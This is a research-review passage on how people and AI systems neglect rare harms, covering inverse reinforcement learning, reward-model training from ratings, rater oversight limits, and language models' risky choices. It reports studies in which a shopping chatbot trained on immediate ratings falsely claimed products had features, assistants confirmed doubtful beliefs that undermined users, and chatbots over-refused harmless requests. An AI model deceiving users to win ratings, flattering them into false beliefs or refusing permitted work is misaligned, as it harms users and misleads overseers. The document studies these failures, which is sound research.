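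This model can represent a driver who wrongly thinks the shortcut is safe. But its agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule on everything they observe, so a fleet manager who had read 10,000 logs would estimate the crash rate roughly correctly and act on that estimate. The model cannot represent someone who knows the record but decides from a few remembered trips.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people plan sensibly but are wrong about what their actions will do. In their equations, the value of an action is

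$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}$$

*T* gives the probability of each next situation *s*′, and γ discounts future rewards. Standard methods set *T* to the real probabilities, but Reddy and colleagues set it to the person's beliefs. To separate beliefs from rewards, they first collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward. They find the *T* that makes that behaviour most probable, then use it to infer rewards on new tasks. In a simulated grid world, this recovered rewards that standard inverse reinforcement learning got wrong. A method that learned beliefs and rewards together beat random guessing but did much worse than this two-step method.

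In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. The players crashed a lot, and their moves made more sense if they believed the game ran slower than it really did. When software used these inferred beliefs to translate each move into the one the player seemed to intend, people crashed significantly less often. That is good evidence that using the inferred beliefs can help players, but the study did not test whether the method could recover real people's unknown rewards.

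With a small set of situations, *T* could give the crash a probability of 0.0002, so this method can represent underweighting. But for continuous situations, the paper uses a *T* that predicts a single outcome, so the modeled driver would be certain either that a crash will happen or that it won't. *T* also stays fixed, so it can't capture how real drivers change after a crash. Beliefs learned on one hazard may not carry over to another, because a driver has a separate history with each.

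Other methods change the person's attitude to risk. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues proposed one in 2017 that uses coherent risk measures, which *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) develops further. A coherent risk measure scores an uncertain cost *Z* by its average under the worst of a set 𝒰 of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

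The engineers infer the set of probabilities from the person's choices. A common measure of this kind is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. For the shortcut, crashes make up a tenth of the worst 1% of trips, so a driver using this measure would accept it only if a crash cost less than 10. That is even further from 5,000 than the prospect theory estimate. A set that left out the true probabilities could in principle underweight the crash, but the usual measures range from neutral to extremely cautious.

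In a 2020 paper on robots that work with risk-aware people, Minae Kwon and colleagues kept the noisy-expert model but scored each action with cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory. In their user studies, this model predicted people's suboptimal choices better than the ordinary noisy model did. The theory's weighting formula can represent underweighting of rare events if its exponent is above 1, and an exponent of about 1.23 would explain a driver who accepts the risk of a crash costing 5,000. With an exponent from experiments where people are told the odds, the formula would reproduce the ceiling of 119. In both cases the weighting curve is fixed, so it can't capture how a driver's choices shift with recent experience.

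*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar, models a demonstrator who learns from experience. This agent updates its values after each outcome, and a prospect theory value function distorts how much each surprise counts. Engineers fit the function's parameters to the agent's behaviour. The function distorts the size of outcomes but does not affect which ones come to mind, so the model cannot directly represent reliance on a small sample. A function that plays down very large losses could still imitate the driver's choices, but the engineers would then wrongly conclude that the driver cares little about crashes, when the driver is actually neglecting their probability.

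### The black swan hypothesis

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that rare disasters can happen without the unexpected change in the world that people often blame, because people misjudge how bad an event is and how likely it is. One of its examples is Victor Prather, who rode a balloon to 113,720 feet in 1961 to test a space suit. He opened his faceplate for fresh air after the flight, slipped into the sea during the recovery, and drowned when the suit filled with water.

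Under this definition, a black swan must meet two conditions. The person must perceive the loss as much milder than it is, and must treat its probability as zero when it is small but positive. A driver who recalls no crash fits the second condition. But a driver who knows that a crash costs 5,000 and neglects only its probability fails the first, so the shortcut would not count as a black swan.

Lee and colleagues say that their probability curve captures the findings of cumulative prospect theory, but for losses it gives small probabilities too little weight, while Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives them too much. Lee and colleagues' curve also conflicts with their own insurance example, in which people pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. It fits another of their examples much better, a worker in a dangerous job who has never seen an accident, so in effect they have modeled decisions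 from experience.

Some of their theorems cover when misperception changes the best policy. They show that it can't when there is only one step, but in that case each action has a certain reward, so there is no probability to misjudge. They also claim that it can't when there are only two states, however many steps there are. This looks wrong as stated, because the proof drops the difference between two actions' immediate rewards, and the shortcut is appealing only because it gives 1 unit now. A driver with only two states, a working car and a wrecked one, could still accept the risk because they misjudged it. With three states and two steps, they show that misperception can change the best policy, as it does with the shortcut.

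The paper's main theorem compares the true value of a policy with its value as the person perceives it. As the person gathers more data, their estimate converges to the perceived value, but under the paper's conditions a gap between the perceived and true values remains. This would be a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because more recordings of the same driver would only give a more precise estimate of the driver's distorted view.

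But the theorem assumes that the distortion exists and that experience never corrects it, whereas a driver who crashes may well give up the shortcut. It is also about the value of one policy at a time, and a person could misjudge the value of every road but still rank the roads correctly and choose well. We can't tell from Prather's death whether he misjudged the risk of an open faceplate or didn't think of it. Lee and colleagues report no experiments. They show that a fixed misperception can be enough to cause rare disasters in an unchanging world, but not how many real disasters happen this way.

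## What ratings record when harm is rare

Engineers who train a reward model ask people which behaviour is better, so they don't have to work out why a driver takes the shortcut. The answers depend on how much of the risk the raters can see.

If engineers give raters the odds in writing, the raters decide from description, and the laboratory findings predict that they will give the crash too much weight. If engineers instead play a complete recording of one trip on each road, raters experience a sample of one, so nearly all of them will see an uneventful trip and prefer the shortcut. If the recording stops as the car turns onto the shortcut, the findings make no definite prediction, because the rater has to imagine how the trip ends. A rater who drives that road every day will probably think of uneventful trips, while one who has just read an accident report will probably think of a crash.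 Most ratings of chatbots resemble this last case, because raters judge the advice before it helps or hurts anyone.

These are only predictions. In the experiments people chose gambles for themselves, and they may judge someone else's behaviour differently.

### Comparing one trip with another

Suppose an unbiased rater compares complete recordings of the shortcut and the long way. The shortcut ends 1 unit ahead on 999 trips in 1,000 and 4,999 units behind on the remaining trip. For each trip, the rater correctly prefers whichever route did better.

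Suppose the reward model receives only the choice of road. Let Δ be the shortcut's score minus the long way's, and let *q* be the share of comparisons that the shortcut wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(\Delta) = -q\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - q$$

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that σ(Δ) equals *q*, so

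$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln 999 \approx 6.9$$

The cost of a crash appears nowhere in this formula.

| Cost of a crash | Shortcut's average result per trip | Comparisons the shortcut wins | Shortcut's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.95 | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 500 | +0.5 | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 5,000 | −4 | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 5 million | −4,999 | 99.9% | 6.9 |

A set of 200 comparisons, like a driver's first 200 trips, has an 82% chance of containing no crash. The shortcut then wins every comparison, and the loss keeps falling as its lead Δ grows, so the engineers' limits on the size of scores determine the lead. If exactly one of the 200 comparisons contains a crash, the best-fitting lead is ln 199, or about 5.3, which still puts the shortcut far ahead.

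Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but doesn't reach the reward model. Here, that is whether the trip ended in a crash. They prove that a reward model trained on such comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. This ranking can be the exact reverse of the ranking by results. Suppose a third road gains 2 units per trip and ends in the same 5,000-unit crash once in 100 trips, and raters compare every pair of roads equally often.

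| Road | Average result per trip | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 0 | 0.6% |
| Shortcut | −4 | 50.4% |
| Third road | −48 | 99.0% |

The most dangerous road gets the highest score, even though every rater judged every pair of trips correctly. So a reward model can neglect a rare disaster even when the raters aren't biased. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking by wins matches the ranking by averages if the hidden context scatters the value of every option in the same way, as when raters are equally noisy about all of them. The roads don't meet that condition, because the long way always gives the same result, while the shortcut is usually slightly better and occasionally disastrous. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by averages, even from an unlimited number of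 them.

Engineers could ask raters for numbers instead. If raters wrote down what each trip was worth, including −4,999 for the crash, a model that learned the average would arrive at the correct −4. Real rating scales don't go that low. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), annotators rated sampled answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers built comparisons from the ratings. On that scale, a rater might give an uneventful shortcut trip 6, the long way 5 and a crash 1. The shortcut would then average 5.995, higher than the long way. It would average less than the long way only if the crash were rated below −994.

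### When the reward model sees the crash

Engineers can also show the reward model the whole recording, so a trip that ends in a crash gets its own score. The model then learns that crashes are bad, which is an improvement, but it learns little about how bad they are.

Suppose 73% of raters prefer an uneventful shortcut trip to the long way. That gives the uneventful trip a lead of 1 point, so a point is worth one unit. A machine that maximises its average score will avoid the shortcut only if a crash scores at least 999 points below the long way, and the true difference is 4,999 points.

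If the difference were 10 points, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that about 1 rater in 22,000 prefers the crash. If it were 4,999 points, the model would predict that nobody does. In both cases, engineers who collect a few thousand comparisons will therefore see every rater choose the long way. Training also does little to widen the difference, since at 10 points the loss on each of these comparisons is already about 0.00005. With a 10-point penalty, the machine takes the shortcut, because its average score is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10, or about 0.99 points above the long way.

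Collecting more recordings of crashes doesn't help engineers estimate the size of the penalty, because raters agree about all of them. The size can be inferred only when raters disagree. Engineers could compare a chain of harms, from a scratch to a dent to a broken axle, each close enough to the next that some raters disagree about which is worse. But if neighboring harms differed by 3 points, a gap at which about 1 rater in 21 would rank them in the opposite order, the chain would need nearly 1,700 links to reach 5,000 points.

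### Rating before and after the consequences

When raters have to imagine the consequences, the system they are rating can influence what they imagine. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three products, so the customer has to ask about them. If customers rate the chatbot straight after the conversation, it gets a good rating for falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution.

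Liang and colleagues trained language models in two ways. In the standard way, a simulated customer, played by a larger language model, compared two conversations straight away. In the other, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer first decided what to buy, and the larger model simulated how the purchase turned out before the customer compared the conversations. The chatbot's claims still affect what the customer buys, but not whether the product has the feature.

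They then ran a study in which 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. People rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met their requirement. True value was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
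|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly distinguish the two chatbots, although one led people to much worse purchases. The difference in true value was highly significant.

But these bad outcomes were common, so a simulated customer who sees one outcome per conversation will soon meet an unsuitable television. With the shortcut, simulating one outcome per rating gives the same result as the complete recordings. The simulated trip ends well in 999 cases out of 1,000, the rater approves, and the comparisons again favour the shortcut. A rater with hindsight is protected from the chatbot's optimism, but makes a decision from experience, based on a single trial, instead of relying on a forecast.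 Liang and colleagues define the value of an interaction as an average over possible outcomes, which would include the full harm of the crash, but comparisons between single outcomes don't compute that average. The simulator also has to be able to produce crashes, and one that learned from logs without any might never do so.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had eight people install a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations, then asked again when they opened an email on a similar subject, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations that were rated both times, and fell in 32 of those. Ratings of harmfulness changed in only 15 conversations, but rose in all of them. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that the policy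 had ended.

The direction of the effect matches the shopping study, but the evidence is weak. Of the five dimensions tested, only trust changed significantly (p = .045). Over two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework, and an email on a similar subject doesn't prove that any consequence had occurred.

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to classify over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. It looked for conversations that could undermine a person's own judgement, for example because the assistant confirmed a doubtful belief or scripted a message to an ex-partner. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on the advice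 against their own values, often with regret. But users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Few raters would see the conversations that received the low ratings. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of such actions in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. They consider this a lower bound because many people never return to complain. At that rate, someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has an 84% chance of seeing no such case.

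The favourable ratings may not do much damage in training. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke answers that undermine the user's judgement. The picked answers were about as likely to do this as answers chosen at random, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour.

### Harm that raters overlook

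Raters may also miss some of the crashes in front of them, though the discussion so far has assumed they notice every one. People who check many items for a rare target often miss it even when it is in plain view, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10%, and 30% when they appeared on 1%.

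Training doesn't remove the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Rates in real screening are close to the shortcut's. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

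Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. A simple model shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose each item gives the checker a noisy impression, a number that averages 0 for harmless items and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If a share *p* of the items is harmful, a checker who wants to be right as often as possible should report harm when the impression exceeds

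$$1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a share of 50% the threshold is 1.5 and the checker misses 7%, as in the experiment. At 10% the checker misses 22%, and at 1%, 51%. The people in the experiment missed fewer than that. The rule is a bad one if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If it does *K* times as much harm, *p* becomes *pK* in the fraction, and with *K* = 99 the checker should use the same threshold at 1% as at 50%. The model leaves out another cause of misses, that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

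When raters overlook some harms, a reward model can learn a penalty that is far too small. Suppose the shortcut sometimes leaves visible damage under the car that should count as heavily as a crash, and raters miss it 30% of the time. Those who notice it prefer the long way, while those who miss it see an ordinary shortcut trip, and 73% of them prefer the shortcut. The long way then wins 78% of these comparisons, so the model scores a trip with damage only 1.3 points below the long way. When raters noticed every crash, the size of the penalty was uncertain. Here the ratings lead to a definite figure that is thousands of times too small, and more ratings of the same kind will make it more precise without correcting it.

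The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also raised false alarms.

People who check the work of AI agents seem to have a similar difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some of the agents' tasks contained a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They were often highly confident after missing a defect. The numbers are small, but the pattern is similar to that of Barron and Yechiam's students, who took the gamble less often right after a loss.

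Content moderators also look for rare harms, but recent studies measure whole moderation systems. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that about 84% of the posts flagged by Bluesky's moderation service were harmful, but that it had flagged only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. The service combines automated labelling with human oversight, so the 78% it missed include posts that no person looked at. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) suggests using AI to send reviewers the posts most likely to break the rules. Given the low-prevalence effect, those reviewers should miss fewer of the harmful posts they see, because harmful posts would be more common in their queue, but nobody would check the posts that the AI ranked low.

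### Raters who read about a hazard

Raters who read about a risk are likely to make the opposite error. Suppose a crash on the shortcut loses only 500 units, so that the shortcut gains half a unit per trip on average. Prospect theory gives a described 1 in 1,000 chance a weight of about 0.0084, so the crash counts as a loss of 4.2 and the rater rejects a shortcut that is worth taking. That weight is only a rough guide, but when Kahneman and Tversky asked people in 1979 to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss and a sure loss that was equally bad on average, 80% chose the sure loss. A reward model trained on those answers would score the sure loss 1.4 points above the gamble.

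Some described hazards will not have this effect. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) argues that people easily recall events that stir strong emotions and may underestimate disasters that have never happened. The paper is a review and includes no data on raters.

The most likely place to find the error is over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators found unwarranted refusals in 10% to 21.5% of responses, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. These rates are on the high side because a response counted as a refusal unless all three annotators agreed that it wasn't. Automated counts can also be too high. In *The Alignment Veto*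 (2025), people reviewed 500 responses that an AI judge had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 136 of them.

It is less clear that raters cause over-refusal by exaggerating described risks. *RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on harmless prompts containing alarming words, each paired with a helpful answer and a refusal, and found that the models' behaviour varied widely. If all raters were strongly biased towards refusal, the reward models would probably lean that way too, though developers also train them on different data.

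The question raters are asked could explain much of this. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which raters judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and tested both on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The harmlessness model preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and the helpfulness model preferred it 52.4% of the time. But on ordinary requests, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Raters who judge only harm have no reason to consider what the user loses when a chatbot refuses, so even perfectly calibrated raters would produce a model that undervalues help.

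Developers also make many of these judgements for the raters. The annotators in *Rule Based Rewards* worked from a content policy that gave a 7 to a perfect refusal of a prompt the chatbot should refuse. A rater who applies a rule isn't weighing probabilities. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a language model from NVIDIA, the developers generated refusals to safe prompts and labelled them as the worse answer, so the labels didn't depend on any rater's sense of danger. *FalseReject* (2025) asked annotators directly whether a blanket refusal could fail to give the user valuable guidance. That question makes raters consider what users lose when a chatbot is too cautious, which a description of a hazard usually leaves out.

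The clearest evidence that reading more can lead to rejecting more comes from machines. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked other AI systems' work on compliance tasks, and any evidence of an error was always visible. Across 4,551 judgements, elaborate accounts of the procedure behind the work made some checkers confidently reject correct work, but did not make the checkers miss errors. Those accounts described procedures, not dangers, so the result is only loosely connected to the weighting of rare events.

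A direct test would be fairly easy to run. One group of raters would read the crash rate, and another would watch a few dozen complete trips on each road. Both groups would say which road a machine should take if a crash cost 500 and if it cost 5,000. The description–experience gap predicts that, at either cost, most raters who read the rate would reject the shortcut and most who watched the trips would accept it.

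## Language models: trained on descriptions, tested on experience

Language models learn mostly from text, which distorts how often rare events happen because people seldom write about uneventful trips. Suppose 1 in 1,000 trips on the shortcut ends in a crash, and a crash is 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary trip to end up in a news story, court record or forum post. About half the trips in the written record would then end in a crash. A model that took its odds from such text would exaggerate the danger.

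A language model can also learn the opposite from text. Drivers write that they have taken a shortcut for years without trouble, and psychologists publish papers on how students chose between two buttons. So a model could have picked up either human pattern. It could also neglect rare events for a reason unrelated to people.

### A hundred rounds with feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave the same four tasks to 110 people and two inexpensive language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each person or run of a model did one task, choosing between two options for 100 rounds. Neither the people nor the models were told the odds, but after every round they saw what both options had paid.

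The models received the history of earlier rounds in one of two formats. In the chat format, those rounds were earlier messages in the conversation. In the list format, every new prompt repeated the complete record of choices and payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky ran each combination of model, format and task 40 times.

The table shows how often people and models chose option B. The last column gives the calculated rate for a player who always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round and tosses a coin after a tie.

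| Option A | Option B | People | GPT, chat | GPT, list | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list | Last-outcome player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for sure | Win 1 (90%) or lose 10 (10%) | 71% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 74% | 90% |
| 0 for sure | Lose 1 (90%) or win 10 (10%) | 28% | 49% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 10% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 91% | 59% | 77% | 67% | 96% | 75% |
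| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, paying only when A does not | 65% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 50% |

The first task is a small version of the shortcut. Its gamble usually gains 1 but loses 0.1 on average. People took it in 71% of rounds, and the models took it in 74% to 90%. In the second task, the gamble is worth taking, but both people and models mostly avoided it. By these averages, the models have the same bias as people, often more strongly.

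The round-by-round choices look quite different. In the first task, the models matched the last-outcome player in 81% to 98% of rounds, compared with 67% for people. In the fourth task, both models in the chat format matched that player in practically every round. The pattern persisted in the list format, although a model with the whole record in its prompt could easily have compared the two average payoffs.

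After the gamble lost 10, the models rarely chose it in the next round, but they nearly returned to their usual rate one round later. People showed the wave that psychologists had found before, and the loss affected them least three rounds later. People also reacted to surprises in a way the models didn't. After playing safe, they switched to the gamble 58% of the time if it had just lost 10, and 48% of the time if it had just won 1.

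An average close to people's is therefore poor evidence that a model inherited the bias. Someone who averages three randomly remembered rounds would take the first gamble about 73% of the time, and so would someone who follows the last outcome but sometimes chooses at random. Gemini in the list format came within 3 points of the human average, but it followed the last outcome much more closely than people did.

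GPT-4o mini's 49% in the second task is even more misleading. It looks like the best result in that row because the gamble has the higher average payoff, but 92% of the model's choices fit a rule of staying after a positive payoff and switching after anything else. The safe option always pays 0 and the gamble usually loses 1, so a player following this rule switches almost every round and chooses the gamble about half the time.

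Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the models favour the last outcome because they are built to predict the next word, which usually depends most on recent text. They don't test this explanation. The models might also have absorbed a general human tendency from text without the finer pattern, but favouring the last outcome explains most of the results without any copying from people.

A system that followed this rule on the shortcut, and learned every evening how both roads turned out, would take the shortcut on 999 mornings in 1,000. After a crash it would take the long way once, then go back to the shortcut. Over many years it would crash about as often as a cloned car that always takes the shortcut, and more often than a driver who gives up the shortcut after the first crash.

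### Lists of past outcomes

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024, and newer models handle risk differently. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two options, presented either with stated odds or as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Neither group got feedback, so reading the lists was closer to studying someone else's records than to learning from their own choices.

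Ge and colleagues compared people and models with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. They measured how closely choice rates correlated with that agent's choices across all versions of the questions, where 1 is a perfect match. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), which are trained to work through problems step by step, scored between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 0.5, and people scored 0.14.

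Replacing the odds with lists of payoffs moved all seven leading commercial models away from the ideal agent. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People's choices moved closer to the ideal agent's. Most of the openly available models Ge and colleagues tested, including those trained for reasoning, also showed a large gap.

Among the openly available models, those trained in mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to the ideal agent than their conversational counterparts. In one family, Olmo 3, Ge and colleagues tested the versions saved after each stage of training. The later stages, training on preferred and rejected answers and then reinforcement learning, had no systematic effect. The researchers suspect that the two types diverge in the first stage of fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers.

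These results say little about rare events, because the gambles contain hardly any. There were three pairs, each also presented as losses.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Average of option 1 | Average of option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 100 (33%) | Win 96 (34%) | 33 | 32.64 |
| Win 5,000 (80%) | Win 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Win 7 (10%) | Win 4 (20%) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The lowest probability is 10%, and it appears only in a choice between two risky options, where the difference between description and experience tends to be small.

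A more serious problem is that in all six versions, the option more likely to come out ahead in a single round also has the better average. In the second pair, for example, the gamble beats the sure 3,500 four times out of five and is also worth more on average. So a person who always picked what usually wins, which is how Blavatskyy summarised choices from experience, would look perfectly rational here. The experiment can't show whether people moved towards the ideal agent because the lists helped them weigh the outcomes accurately or because they went by a few payoffs in each list.

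For the same reason, neglect of rare events is unlikely to explain why the conversational models moved away from the ideal agent. The order of the options in the prompt also strongly influenced them, which suggests that they had trouble comparing the options.

Sampling error may also account for part of the gap. In a list of 20 payoffs, one extra win of 100 raises the average by 5, while the true averages in the first pair differ by only 0.36. Even a reader who averaged both lists correctly could easily pick the option that is worse in the long run. Many of the models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, as one would expect if the short lists were often misleading.

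Ge and colleagues also fitted the probability-weighting formula from prospect theory, in which an exponent above 1 means underweighting rare events. None of the leading commercial models had an exponent above 1 when given lists of payoffs. But the exponents aren't reliable. For people who read the odds, the exponent was 0.79 in one version of the calculation and 0.13 in another that fitted about as well.

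Other studies found different patterns. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of choice to a betting task and found that every language model distorted probabilities more than people did, treating unlikely events as even less likely. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to answer as real survey respondents from four cities, given their age, gender, education and income. In lotteries with stated odds, both models chose more cautiously than the respondents had.

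### Copying choices reported in the prompt

A model could still copy people if it were told what they chose. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with GPT-4o and the openly available Qwen2.5-72B, using 100 separate runs per condition.

The researchers first told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly equal value, but that people had been found to prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount in one of the currencies. When the sure amount was also 10, so that copying the human preference did not reduce the expected payoff, 37.5% of runs followed that preference by taking the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5, 17% of runs still followed it.

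In the next study, the reported choices gave no evidence of which currency people liked, because people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. When Yechiam and Tarabeih read GPT-4o's answers, they found that in every run it had treated the choices as evidence of a preference for Tenits. Engineers who use drivers' choices to infer how bad a crash is can make a similar mistake.

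The third study used loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models read about a made-up experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose a set amount between $2 and $7. In one version most people rejected a toss that could lose $5, and in the other most accepted even a toss that could lose $6. The models then decided whether to accept the same tosses. The table gives the weight their choices implied for losses relative to gains, where 1 means equal weight.

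| Reported experiment | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious people, 10,583 participants | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Cautious people, 43 participants | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Bold people, 10,583 participants | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Bold people, 43 participants | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The size of the experiment made no significant difference to how readily the models copied its participants, whether there were 43 or ten thousand. Forty-three people are weak evidence about how people in general behave, and no evidence about how a model should choose.

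Finally, the models read the abstracts of real meta-analyses that describe loss aversion as a bias. After reading one that put the human weight on losses at 1.96, GPT-4o gave losses a weight of 1.79. After one that put it at 1.07, GPT-4o's weight was 1.04, compared with 1.09 without any abstract. The effect on Qwen was much smaller, with weights of 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. This study is less convincing than the others, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, and a model that followed this instruction could hardly ignore the abstract.

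None of these gambles had a rare outcome, and the models copied behaviour described in the prompt, so the experiments don't show that models absorb biases in the same way from their training text. They do suggest a risk for companies that put records of past decisions into a prompt. An assistant that reads that nine drivers in ten take the shortcut may recommend it, even if the prompt includes a note that drivers neglect the risk of crashes. The copying weakened in a follow-up in which GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together. The reported behaviour then affected its answer only for the toss with equal gains and losses, where either choice had the same average payoff.

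### Fine-tuning on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of copying. It describes Centaur, a version of Meta's general language model Llama 3.1 70B that was trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The data cover 160 experiments, written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

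Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, the person's choices and any feedback. Training adjusted a small set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as in the original model, to make the person's responses more probable. The rest of the transcript served only as input. This is behavioural cloning, with the model learning to imitate each response given everything the person had seen and done up to that point.

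Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) kept 10% of the participants out of training and measured how well Centaur predicted those participants' responses. Their preprint, *Centaur*, reports results for decisions from experience and from description separately. The scores are average losses, so lower is better. The percentages convert each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual response.

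| Type of decision | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From experience | 0.369 (69%) | 0.434 (65%) | 0.540 (58%) |
| From description | 0.534 (59%) | 0.757 (47%) | 0.612 (54%) |

Fine-tuning reduced the loss by 0.22 on decisions from description but by only 0.07 on decisions from experience. Even before fine-tuning, Llama predicted choices from experience better than the psychological model did. It may have relied on the person's earlier responses, since people tend to repeat themselves. Binz and colleagues found signs of this in a large set of choices between gambles. When Centaur had to predict each choice without the person's previous answers, it did only about as well as the psychological models.

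The model that Centaur outperforms in the first row is also a weak comparison. It is a version of the updating model with the same parameters for everyone, and Erev and colleagues had found that random recall predicts most people better. Binz and colleagues didn't compare Centaur with a random-recall model, so Centaur's lead doesn't show that it learned to rely on small samples as people do.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person through a whole task. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play three tasks on its own, feeding its choices back into the prompt. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people. In another, its runs showed the same mixture of learning styles as the human players, instead of a single average style. That matters for rare risks, because a clone that averages its demonstrators doesn't reproduce the careful minority.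 But the task with decisions from experience was not among the three, and the published scores don't measure how much weight Centaur gives to a rare loss.

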